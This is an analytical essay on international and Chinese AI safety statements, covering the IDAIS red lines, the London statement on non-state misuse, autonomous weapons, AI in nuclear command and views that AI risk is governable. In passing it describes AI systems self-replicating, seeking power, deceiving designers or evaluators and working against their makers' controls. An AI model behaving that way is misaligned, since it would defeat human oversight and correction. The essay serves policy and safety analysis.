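The line on autonomous replication or improvement forbids any system that can copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". This is mainly a defence against recursive self-improvement, but it is also relevant to weapons. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) explains that if AI systems speed up AI development, models may become dangerously good at hacking or weapons work before governments notice, which leaves little time to intervene or to coordinate with other countries.

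On power seeking, the signatories wrote that no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The scope of this rule depends on how "unduly" is defined, because an agent that trades shares well gains some influence for itself and its owner, and hardly anyone would want to ban that. A regulator would need a list of specific prohibited acts, such as collecting passwords that nobody gave the agent.

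The red line on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or that violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. To apply it, testers have to compare what people can do with the model to what they could do with textbooks and a search engine. Researchers call the difference "uplift". It depends on the person's expertise, since an answer that greatly helps a student may be no help to a virologist.

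Under the fourth line, no system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent ...". The word "autonomously" excludes many AI-assisted attacks. A model that writes attack code for a criminal, who then runs it one step at a time, would not cross the line even if the victim lost just as much.

The last red line, on deception, is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other four. The others would be hard to enforce without this one, because regulators mostly find out what a model can do by testing it.

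Several of these red lines are very strict because they forbid an ability and not just an act. A model needs similar skills to repair a flaw in a program and to exploit one, so a developer cannot easily remove only the ability to exploit. Under the signatories' proposals, developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross a line. Governments would register large models and training runs, and a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules good enough.

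### Venice and Shanghai

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to the press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The signatories called AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something, like a stable climate, that benefits every country whether or not it contributes. Each country is tempted to leave others to provide such a good, which is one reason for an international agreement.

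IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is the longest and most practical of the first three texts. It proposes that every state set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that these authorities write a joint plan for emergencies. Developers would have to test their models against "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be approaching a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the threshold, but for those above it, developers would have to give the authorities a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe, strong enough to convince other scientists. The signatories did not want to rely on tests alone, because tests give only a rough understanding of a model.

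The signatories also called for research into verification, which would let one state check another's claims about its AI systems. Verification might use auditors, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. An agreement between China and the United States would probably depend on such methods more than on anything else in the text, and the signatories acknowledged that scientists still had to develop them. Fortune (2024) presented the proposals as measures against malicious use, but nearly all of them would also apply to loss of control.

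The statement scientists signed in Shanghai in July 2025 concentrated on deception. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, but this one referred to systems that already worked against their makers' controls, and Concordia AI saw heightened urgency in the change. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and verifiable global red lines. They framed these lines as limits on behaviour. Such limits are more practical than a ban on abilities, since inspectors can look for a record of what a system has done, but they may also mean acting later.

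Support for red lines has since spread beyond the dialogues. Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its *Individual Signatories* list also includes Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the founder of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

### The London statement: a lower floor and a higher ceiling

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. It focused on what non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals, could do with AI. Tsinghua CISS had published six essays on the same problem in March, after discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One essay is about terrorists' use of large language models, and another is about whether China and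 the United States can contain the risk.

The London signatories argue that AI strengthens malicious people by "lowering the floor for who can cause harm", so that they need less skill, money and help to do serious damage, and by increasing the most harm they can cause. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats, had made the same argument about biology nine months earlier in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025).

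A cyberattack involves a series of tasks. The attacker studies the target, finds a weakness, writes a program that exploits it, gets in, stays in unnoticed, and steals or breaks something. Each task used to need a specialist, and a gang that lacked one could not complete the attack. If an AI model can do the missing task, the gang no longer needs that specialist. The model can also make attacks larger, because it can repeat the work against thousands of targets at once, while a human team has to choose a few.

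The signatories cite attacks that once needed well-resourced organisations, such as shutting down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets or air traffic control. They state that frontier systems can now finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. States could already carry out attacks like these, so the greater potential for harm in the cyber domain comes mostly from more people carrying out more attacks. In biology, the signatories are describing attacks worse than any carried out before, including with pathogens more dangerous than any in nature.

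### Why biological misuse comes later

The statement puts biology on "a slower timeline" without explicitly explaining the delay. Its evidence suggests the delay arises because AI has improved fastest at the parts of the work that people do on paper. Within two years, frontier systems went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In controlled studies, people with access to AI wrote substantially better virology protocols than people with only the internet. But by mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with only some steps of the laboratory work itself.

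Someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, handle living organisms and repeat failed experiments, whereas malicious software requires none of this and is easy to copy. AI agents may reduce this difference, since the signatories expect them to coordinate multi-step laboratory work and help build specialised biological models. Models trained on genomes have already designed new organisms that survive.

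Evidence on the biological threat is also harder to collect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says that researchers who study how much AI helps with weapons may break security laws or weapons treaties by doing or publishing the work, and that governments classify much of the relevant data. Bengio chairs the report, so it is not fully independent of the London statement.

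The slower timeline is less reassuring because defences against disease are slow too. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nothing comparable exists for people. The signatories describe the main defences (antiviral drugs, air filtration, protective equipment and outbreak monitoring) as still at an early stage and unevenly spread between countries.

### What the London signatories propose

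Under the cyber measures, governments and developers would agree in advance on capability thresholds, the levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. The signatories want these rules set in a "legal compact" so that they do not depend on voluntary promises alone. During a delay, the developer would let verified defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before anyone else had access. This matters most for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released.

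After release, developers of the most capable closed models would check users' identities and watch for misuse, with some protection for privacy. The checks would need to stop criminals with borrowed credentials without shutting out honest security researchers, many of whom work alone and have no employer to vouch for them.

Governments would also share signs of AI-assisted attacks with each other and with industry. The signatories single out arrangements between the leading AI powers as essential, and would welcome cooperation between developers and Interpol. Sharing these signs is probably the most difficult measure in the text for China and the United States, because each accuses the other of hacking and a warning about an attack can reveal how the sender detected it.

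The signatories propose that developers of open-weight models filter dangerous biological material out of the data before training. Once a model's weights are public, users can easily remove refusals added by training, but they would need another source for knowledge the model never acquired. A determined user could still train the model further on the missing data, so the signatories want governments to protect the most worrying datasets on pathogens. They describe filtering as a way to slow the spread of dangerous biological abilities until a stronger safeguard exists.

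The signatories call screening of synthetic DNA an immediate priority. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from manufacturers. A manufacturer that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and often checks the customer as well, before filling the order. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. But a buyer refused by one company can try another that does not screen, so the signatories want screening to be mandatory and coordinated between countries. Screening may also miss a newly designed pathogen whose sequence does not resemble that of any known dangerous organism.

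Other proposals include government testing of whether models actually make novices and experts more capable, and tiered oversight like the safety grades for biological laboratories. For the long term, the signatories want public funding for replacing outdated systems, translating code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Yao regrets that AI models lack such guarantees, but they are achievable for some ordinary software.

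The London text does not use the phrase "red line" or repeat the demand for a third of research budgets. Thresholds have largely replaced the red lines. The change makes sense if the signatories accept their own evidence, because models that find and exploit flaws in every major browser are at least close to the 2024 red line on cyberattacks. A threshold sets out what a developer should do next with such a model, whereas the Beijing text would forbid it. However, the signatories do not give a number or a test for any threshold, so governments would still have to define them, which is the most contentious part.

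They end with an argument for people who care more about AI's benefits than its dangers. The Chernobyl accident crippled the nuclear industry worldwide, and they expect a serious AI catastrophe to destroy public trust in the same way. The two versions that Tsinghua AIR published give different figures for the stakes, both without a calculation. The figures are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English original, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation.

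### Who signed

Yao, Bengio and Russell have signed all five statements. Huang signed only in Beijing, and Zeng signed the first three. The organisers' lists are inconsistent about whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed in Venice. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

People from Chinese companies have signed joint statements since 2024. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, signed in Shanghai.

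| Statement | From Chinese companies | From ministries or their institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | None | None |
| Beijing, 2024 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (AsiaInfo and China Broadband Capital) | None |
| Venice, 2024 | Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | None |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Zhu Yibo (Stepfun), Tian Tian (RealAI) | Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT) |
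| London, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell and describes the rest only as researchers and governance experts.

The first four lists of signatories include no serving Chinese ministry officials and nobody from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek. By signing, the leaders of some Chinese developers accepted the red lines in principle, but they did not commit their companies to anything, since the statements contain recommendations and no pledges. The two CAICT signatories may matter more because the academy writes technical standards and advises the ministry, though their signing did not make the statement government policy.

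### Testing the one-year forecast

The London signatories predict that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, or by about 19 April 2027. They also write early in the text that some damage is "now likely", and by the end they expect significant damage in the same year. People could gain these capabilities without causing damage if they don't use them or if defenders stop them.

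"Minimal capacity" could refer to money or to skill. The Chinese translation refers to actors with extremely limited resources, but Tsinghua AIR's introduction and Tsinghua University both refer to limited technical ability. A well-funded group with no good programmers would fit only the second reading. The definitions of non-state actors also differ. The Chinese definition depends on whether a government has authorised the actor, while the English one covers any non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. A private company that hacks under contract to an intelligence service might therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

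The first prediction would fairly count as correct if a person or small group with little money and no hacking background used an available model for most of the technical work and broke into the kind of well-defended system that previously only states could reach. A controlled trial in which novices used a model to take over a realistic copy of a power company's network would also count. A skilled gang working faster with AI would not, nor would a novice sending better fraudulent emails. The second prediction would require a real attack that interrupted an important service or caused large losses, with evidence that AI made it possible.

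Others share the signatories' sense of timing. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, warned that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defence. CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026) quotes them as writing, "The timeline is not years, it is months." In a note on that warning, the law firm Mishcon de Reya expected the most advanced operations to remain limited to capable states, which have the money, data and expertise to adapt models or build their own. It expected criminals and activist hackers to use commercial or open-source tools, mostly to improve what they already do. This is compatible with the London forecast only because that forecast includes the word "certain".

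In July the Paris Peace Forum (2026) reported that criminals and state-linked groups were trying to use AI throughout a cyberattack, from discovering unknown flaws to running the intrusion, though this does not mean they had succeeded. It also described an underground market whose sellers lower the cost and skill that an attack requires. If such a market works, a buyer with minimal skill can get the ability to attack without understanding the model, which is the kind of access the London signatories predicted.

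Even a clear success with AI could fall short of the forecast. Suppose independent security researchers use a commercial model to find a critical flaw in software that most websites depend on, and report it to its maintainers. An intelligence service would value such a discovery highly, so an ability that states once guarded would have spread. But the researchers would be specialists, not novices, and they would have attacked nobody. If word leaked before the flaw was fixed, the case would also show a danger in the signatories' plan for early access, because the more defenders know about a flaw before it is fixed, the more likely it is that someone will leak it.

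Counts of software flaws would need similar care. If AI doubled the number of flaws found in a year and attackers kept exploiting the same share, they would exploit twice as many. The count alone would not show who the attackers were, how much harm they did or whether they used AI.

In early December 2026, the forecast has more than four months left to run. The Five Eyes warning and the note from Mishcon de Reya are also predictions, so they cannot confirm it. The Paris Peace Forum paper is evidence that attackers want these abilities and that sellers are spreading them, but not that people with minimal skill or money can already do what a state can. If an attack of the predicted kind happens, AI's part in it may be hard to prove. The developer of a closed model can search its records for the attacker's requests, but an open-weight model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no records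 with anyone else.

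## Warnings about military AI and autonomous weapons

The London statement deals with terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Chinese scholars also worry about how armed forces will use AI, particularly in weapons that choose their own targets and in nuclear command and control.

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing them, which is roughly the definition in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). A drone that circles over a battlefield and dives at anything its software classifies as a tank meets this definition, but one that a pilot steers by remote control does not, even if software keeps it steady. Many systems fall in between, with software proposing targets and a person approving them.

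### Zeng Yi on human control

Zeng spoke about such weapons on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the other briefers as Secretary-General António Guterres and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic. Zeng warned about extinction in one paragraph and spent more of his briefing on war and diplomacy. The full text is in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023).

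He argued that present AI lacks real understanding, so it should never directly make a decision that ends human lives. For the same reason, he did not want AI to conduct negotiations between countries. He also asked states to stop AI-enabled weapons from spreading, because someone would very probably misuse them.

Zeng wanted human control over every AI-enabled weapon, and said it had to be "sufficient, effective and responsible". He said systems should avoid, for example, cognitive overload, which happens when operators are given more than they can take in. An operator with too many targets to examine is likely to approve nearly all of them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. A rule that only requires a human in the loop would allow one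 officer to make all of these decisions, with 3.6 seconds for each, or a hundred officers to share them, with six minutes for each.

The claim that AI lacks understanding is disputed, and it will persuade fewer people as models improve. At a conference in Beijing in July 2025, Zeng rejected the idea of "machine accountability" and said that responsibility always lies with people, according to CISS (2025). This later argument does not depend on whether AI understands its targets, because a machine could not stand trial either way.

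### A drone that misidentifies its target

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security think tank CISS, spoke on the same panel as Zeng at the World Peace Forum, which Tsinghua co-hosts. She said that if a drone misidentifies a target, it is extremely hard to decide whether the programmer, the commander or the machine is responsible. Xinhua (2025) reported her example without further detail.

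Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy missile launchers in a district. Its software learned to recognise launchers from thousands of photographs. It finds a lorry carrying a drilling rig, classifies it as a launcher and kills the driver. The programmer points out that the software did well in every test and that nobody mentioned drilling rigs. The commander relied on those tests, believed that civilians had left the district, and never chose that lorry. Neither meant to kill a civilian, and criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intended, knew or recklessly ignored. The software selected the lorry, but punishing a machine would be pointless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

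An investigator could narrow the gap by finding out why the software made the mistake. If the training photographs included no civilian lorries with long loads, the developer was careless. If the commander used the drone in fog and its makers had tested it only in clear weather, the commander is largely at fault. But Xiao also said many AI systems are black boxes, which makes legal review and oversight nearly impossible. A human pilot who made the same mistake could at least tell a court what she thought she saw.

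Bruno Angelet, the Belgian ambassador to China, told the panel that whoever allows a system to make decisions is accountable for those decisions. Under that rule, the commander is accountable for the driver's death regardless of what happened inside the network. Officers would then have a strong reason to refuse weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict. The rule seems harsh on a commander who received misleading test results, so it would also have to cover the officials who tested and approved the drone.

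Xiao's argument is about blame. It does not show that autonomous drones would kill more civilians than human pilots do, so a supporter of these weapons could accept it and still argue that a well-tested drone makes fewer mistakes. Xiao also objected that AI copes badly with disorderly surroundings and leaves people less time to react, so a mistake can escalate before anyone corrects it. If the lorry had belonged to a neighbouring country's army, that country would have had to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

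### AI in nuclear command

Zeng told the Security Council that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Few people disagree, but it is harder to decide how much AI to allow in the steps before that decision, which military planners call nuclear command, control and communications. These steps involve satellites and radars that look for a launch, analysts who interpret the signals, and the links that carry warnings and orders.

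Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and thinks that both countries should also weigh its potential benefits. He would have Chinese and American experts break the process down into steps, assess the risk of each, and look for red lines that both sides can accept. His essay appears in a June 2026 collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

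Qi Haotian of Peking University explains in the same collection that a rule about the final decision is not enough, because AI enters nuclear decisions at many points and "controlling the button" is only one of them. If software classifies a signal as incoming missiles, selects the supporting intelligence and ranks the possible responses, a president with ten minutes to decide is relying on information that software has interpreted and filtered. Biased algorithms, bad training data, deepfakes or a cyberattack could distort it.

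Qi is also concerned that AI-assisted reconnaissance may help the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces and destroy them in a first strike. Fearing this, the weaker side might feel that it has to use its weapons or lose them. Keeping AI out of nuclear command would not remove this risk, because the humans making the decision would still be afraid. Qi recommends mutual promises not to use nuclear weapons first, which would require a bigger change from the United States than from China, since China already has a no-first-use policy.

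### The CISS dialogue with Brookings

CISS opened in November 2018, with Fu Ying as its founding chair. Since October 2019 it has held 14 rounds of talks with the Brookings Institution on AI and international security, according to Xiao and colleagues. These are "Track II" talks, in which scholars and former officials discuss topics that their governments cannot or will not discuss. Each side has published research reports, along with three reports on terminology.

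A shared glossary is probably one of the more practical results of these meetings. Suppose two countries agree to ban "autonomous weapons", but one takes the term to mean any weapon that picks its own targets, and the other only a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. The second country could keep building drones that the first believes are banned. "Loss of control", for which CISS found no established Chinese definition, could cause the same trouble. Work on definitions exposes such disagreements before anyone signs, without requiring either side to reveal secrets.

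CISS has some access to the people who would have to apply any rules. It does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries, and military institutions send people to its seminars. CISS's *The 96th Security and Strategy* (2025) records that the National University of Defense Technology took part in a seminar on unmanned systems in September 2025. The Academy of Military Sciences attended another on 1 July 2026, where participants discussed legal reviews of autonomous weapons and the meaning of human control, according to CISS (2026).

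CISS held the July seminar with experts from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), whose director, Robin Geiss, gave a lecture at Tsinghua at about the same time. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Geiss suggested that scientists define critical technical thresholds and that states agree on a moratorium on crossing them, and he wanted China and the United States to take up the idea. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army and a senior fellow at CISS, said that the two countries should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe.

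Geiss also listed principles on which he thought countries broadly agreed, including that AI should be kept strictly out of nuclear command and control. Only weeks earlier, Sun had called a complete ban unrealistic, so even this principle seems less settled than Geiss suggested.

### China's official position and its own military AI

The Chinese government uses much the same language as the scholars. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that people must keep control of all relevant weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway". He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). His remark therefore also criticised a rival. Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and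 Stability?* (2026) that China had already warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

The best recent opportunity to turn such language into law came in Geneva in November 2026. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, discussed whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny.

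The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The United States had also worked to weaken the text, and China never had to say which of its weapons it would give up. The parties now have until 2028 to develop an instrument that may not be binding (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

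The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is adopting AI as fast as it can. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, studied more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. It found that the PLA treats AI as central to one of Xi's top priorities, "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into operations and strategy. Qi writes that both countries already use AI widely in their weapons and support systems, and that neither is likely to make concessions on its own.

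An army can use AI for logistics and intelligence and still insist that people choose the targets, so the policy and the build-up do not strictly contradict each other. They conflict where the military advantage comes from speed or numbers, as with a drone swarm, because having a person check each target takes time that the army wants to save.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) describes the rivalry as a security dilemma. When one country arms to make itself safer, the other cannot be sure of its intentions, so it arms too. Both end up less safe. This explains how a government can sincerely fear military AI and still buy more of it. The account is also convenient for Beijing because it puts neither country at fault.

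### Whether the warnings cost Beijing anything

A sceptic can reply that these positions require little of Beijing. An expert at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense (2023) that nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". On this view, Beijing can promise what it would do anyway, let its professors warn the world about autonomous weapons, and support a treaty that it expects Russia to block. All of this makes the United States look reckless without slowing the PLA down.

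Beijing may have seen the nuclear promise as a real concession. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China resisted a public declaration until November 2024, after months of reported reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Chinese leaders distrust arms control and would see any limit on their AI capabilities as a form of it. Still, the delay may reflect a general dislike of nuclear talks more than concern about the promise itself.

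Some of the scholars' proposals and criticisms apply to China as well as to other countries. Zeng's standard of sufficient and effective control would limit how many drones one operator may supervise, and so how large a swarm the PLA could use. In 2025 he also criticised the unchecked spread of swarm technology into civilian markets, which is awkward for China because it has a very large drone industry. Sun's step-by-step risk assessment would require some openness about nuclear forces, which he admits is hard to achieve. Xiao complained that governments, without making an exception for China's, have not given scientists' initiatives on military AI much attention or respect.

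The objection therefore holds against the general principle of human control, which commits Beijing to very little. It is much weaker against the scholars' proposals, which go well beyond Jiang's statement and the 2021 paper's warning.

### What the two governments have agreed

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, so both countries may still use AI for early warning, analysis and planning, where Qi sees much of the danger.

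Official talks then lapsed until May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing that month to hold a dialogue between their governments. In September they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Chinese summary of that meeting included the line that AI "must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of the 2024 agreement.

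Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer. It said that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control, but did not mention military operations.

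Even Bessent's version would permit many strikes in which machines choose the targets. A single drone strike is hardly a major operation, and a general who approves an offensive is "involved" in it even if machines then choose every target. The drone strike that killed the lorry driver would be allowed. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

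The dialogue and the incident channel also lack any means of enforcement or verification, so Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures can still prevent an accidental war. Qi would limit a crisis channel to establishing whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. The two sides would exchange basic facts, such as when it happened, what it affected and how confident they are about who caused it, and leave blame for later. In the misdirected drone example, such a message could reach the neighbouring country before it retaliated.

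As of early December 2026, the Lima sentence remains the clearest commitment the two countries have made on AI and nuclear weapons. Sun would like them to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and later to extend it to other strategic weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

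## The view that AI risk is governable

Zhou Bowen, Zhang Bo and Xue Lan accept that AI could do catastrophic harm. Xue joined the warning on Capitol Hill that uncontrollable AI is plausible, and Zhang Bo expects people to lose control of any machine more intelligent than they are. But all three trust familiar remedies such as better engineering, testing and regulation more than Zeng does. Other experts in China think it is too early to talk about extinction.

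Their confidence makes most sense by comparison with other dangerous technologies. Zhang Hongjiang, the former chairman of BAAI, told a panel in Beijing in March 2024 that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety, a figure he had heard at a closed-door meeting and believed. He suggested that AI developers should spend 10 or 15%, since their technology might also lead to human extinction, and he wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release. Bit Wise (2024) translated the discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*

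On this view, AI safety is an expensive engineering problem that developers have so far underfunded, and AI risk can be managed in the same way as the risk from nuclear power. People live near reactors because engineers add containment buildings and backup cooling, and because an inspector can close a plant.

A supporter can add that companies release AI in successive versions, so engineers can repair the faults of one version in the next. Governments can also license, inspect and fine those companies. This argument can hold even if a superintelligence would be harmful, as long as people first see many weaker failures, survive them and learn from them.

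### Zhou Bowen on keeping safety level with capability

Zhou's best-known proposal is the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. The name comes from a graph that plots each new model's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical one. If both improve equally, the line through the points rises at 45 degrees. A flatter line means that capability is improving faster than safety, which Zhou thinks is happening now. Elmgren notes in Logogram that Zhou introduced the idea soon after METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph, and may have taken it from that graph.

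The law is a target, and it is vague until someone chooses the units. Suppose a laboratory scores capability on an exam out of 100 and safety as the percentage of harmful requests its model refuses. A gain of ten points on each gives 45 degrees. If the laboratory scores safety out of 1,000 instead, the same progress gives about 84 degrees. METR's graph, which had dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other, is easier to apply because a regulator can ask which protection a particular capability requires.

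Equal progress also preserves any existing gap. If safety starts 20 points behind, a 45-degree line keeps it 20 points behind. Zhou often complains that safety work lags, so by his own account the line should be steeper than 45 degrees for some years.

The paper that sets out the law also contains a roadmap, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". Zhou and his co-authors borrowed its structure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divided causal reasoning into association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). The roadmap has a layer of safety techniques for each of these three kinds of reasoning.

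In the "approximate alignment" layer, developers train a model to behave roughly as they want, for instance by fine-tuning it on good examples. Techniques in the "intervenable" layer let people correct and steer the system more precisely. In the "reflectable" layer, the system examines its own actions and keeps revising its understanding of what people value. For example, at the lowest layer, an agent that orders medicines for a hospital imitates past orders that pharmacists approved of. At the middle layer, a pharmacist can see that the agent is about to order the wrong drug and correct it. At the top layer, the agent works out for itself what would happen to patients if its forecast of demand were wrong, and orders more cautiously.

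According to the paper, o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, had already partly reached the top layer. The paper predicted that the two upper layers would matter more as AI systems progress from perceiving and reasoning to making decisions, acting autonomously and working with others.

Some of this resembles Western work. Elmgren compares the ladder's top layer to Constitutional AI, in which a model consults a written list of values, and to Stuart Russell's idea that machines should remain uncertain about what people want. The top layer also includes world models, which a system uses to predict the consequences of its actions. Some Western researchers make these central to their plans for AI with guaranteed safety.

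Elmgren also finds the sorting questionable. Machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge or behaviour, is in the lowest layer and training on human feedback is in the middle one, although both often work by fine-tuning a model away from bad behaviour. Scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people cannot easily check, is listed as a technique, but it is a goal researchers are still trying to achieve. Elmgren concludes that the ladder points to some helpful areas of research but is not a detailed plan.

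The top layer is also difficult because a system uses its own judgement to reflect on its values. If that judgement is slightly wrong, reflection may make the error worse, which is close to Zeng's worry about small differences in goals. The middle layer would then have to catch the mistake, so human correction is most needed at the top layer, where it is also hardest.

More recently, Zhou has called for a shift from making AI safe to making safe AI. In the older approach, a developer trains a capable model and then adds refusals and filters. Zhou wants developers to design for safety from the start. He has good reason to, because users of an open-weight model can remove safeguards added at the end.

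His main example is a line of research called SafeWork, whose key paper describes the model SafeWork-R1. Its developers fine-tune a model on written-out chains of reasoning. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward when its answer passes an objective check. Elmgren points out that researchers who pursue safety by design usually look for a different architecture or basic method, one that is easier to interpret or comes with mathematical guarantees. He sees no obvious fundamental difference between how SafeWork-R1 is trained and the standard training of frontier models. Most of the other SafeWork research concerns checking AI-written code, reducing false statements and saving computing power.

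SafeWork-R1 may still be safer than its rivals, since ordinary training with better-chosen rewards can improve a model a good deal. But it is weak evidence for a new kind of engineering, and Yao's complaint that nobody can prove how a large model will behave seems to apply to it too.

### Zhang Bo on machines that are too crude

Zhang Bo would reduce the risk by changing the technology itself. He divides AI into three generations. The first consisted of expert systems, which followed rules that people had written. A doctor could read the rule behind a diagnosis, but the program failed when no rule covered the case. Second-generation systems learn from data and can do much more, but in his view they lack robustness, controllability and explainability. A third generation would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, and would have to correct those weaknesses.

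They were the basis for his remark at the 2022 Wuzhen internet conference that people had already lost control of crude machines, well before robots came close to human intelligence.

This makes the problem more tractable, though it sounds like a darker warning than Zeng's. If control has already failed in crude systems, engineers can study the failure today on machines too weak to do much damage. But this uses "control" very loosely, to cover both a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, which is unreliable, and one that hides its intentions from a tester, which is working against people. Engineers might fix the first problem without fixing the second.

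Zhang Bo's distinction between misuse and accidents has a similar gap. A criminal who uses AI to imitate a director's voice and order a bank transfer is misusing it, and the law can punish that. When a hospital chatbot invents a dose, nobody intended harm, so testing and supervision help more than punishment. Zhang Bo would also have remedies ready in case an accident happens anyway. But testing for accidents works because a fault does not change to avoid detection. If a model deceives its evaluators, as Yao fears, no criminal is misusing it, and the tests meant to prevent accidents would fail.

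His advice on procedure has aged well. In 2023 he called for thorough evaluations and predictions during the design of autonomous systems. Elmgren sees a resemblance to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, which both require developers to specify what risk evaluations they will carry out and how these relate to their safeguards. He was less accurate about which dangers were urgent. In 2022 he worried about biased algorithms and deepfake fraud but dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons, a risk the London signatories now take very seriously.

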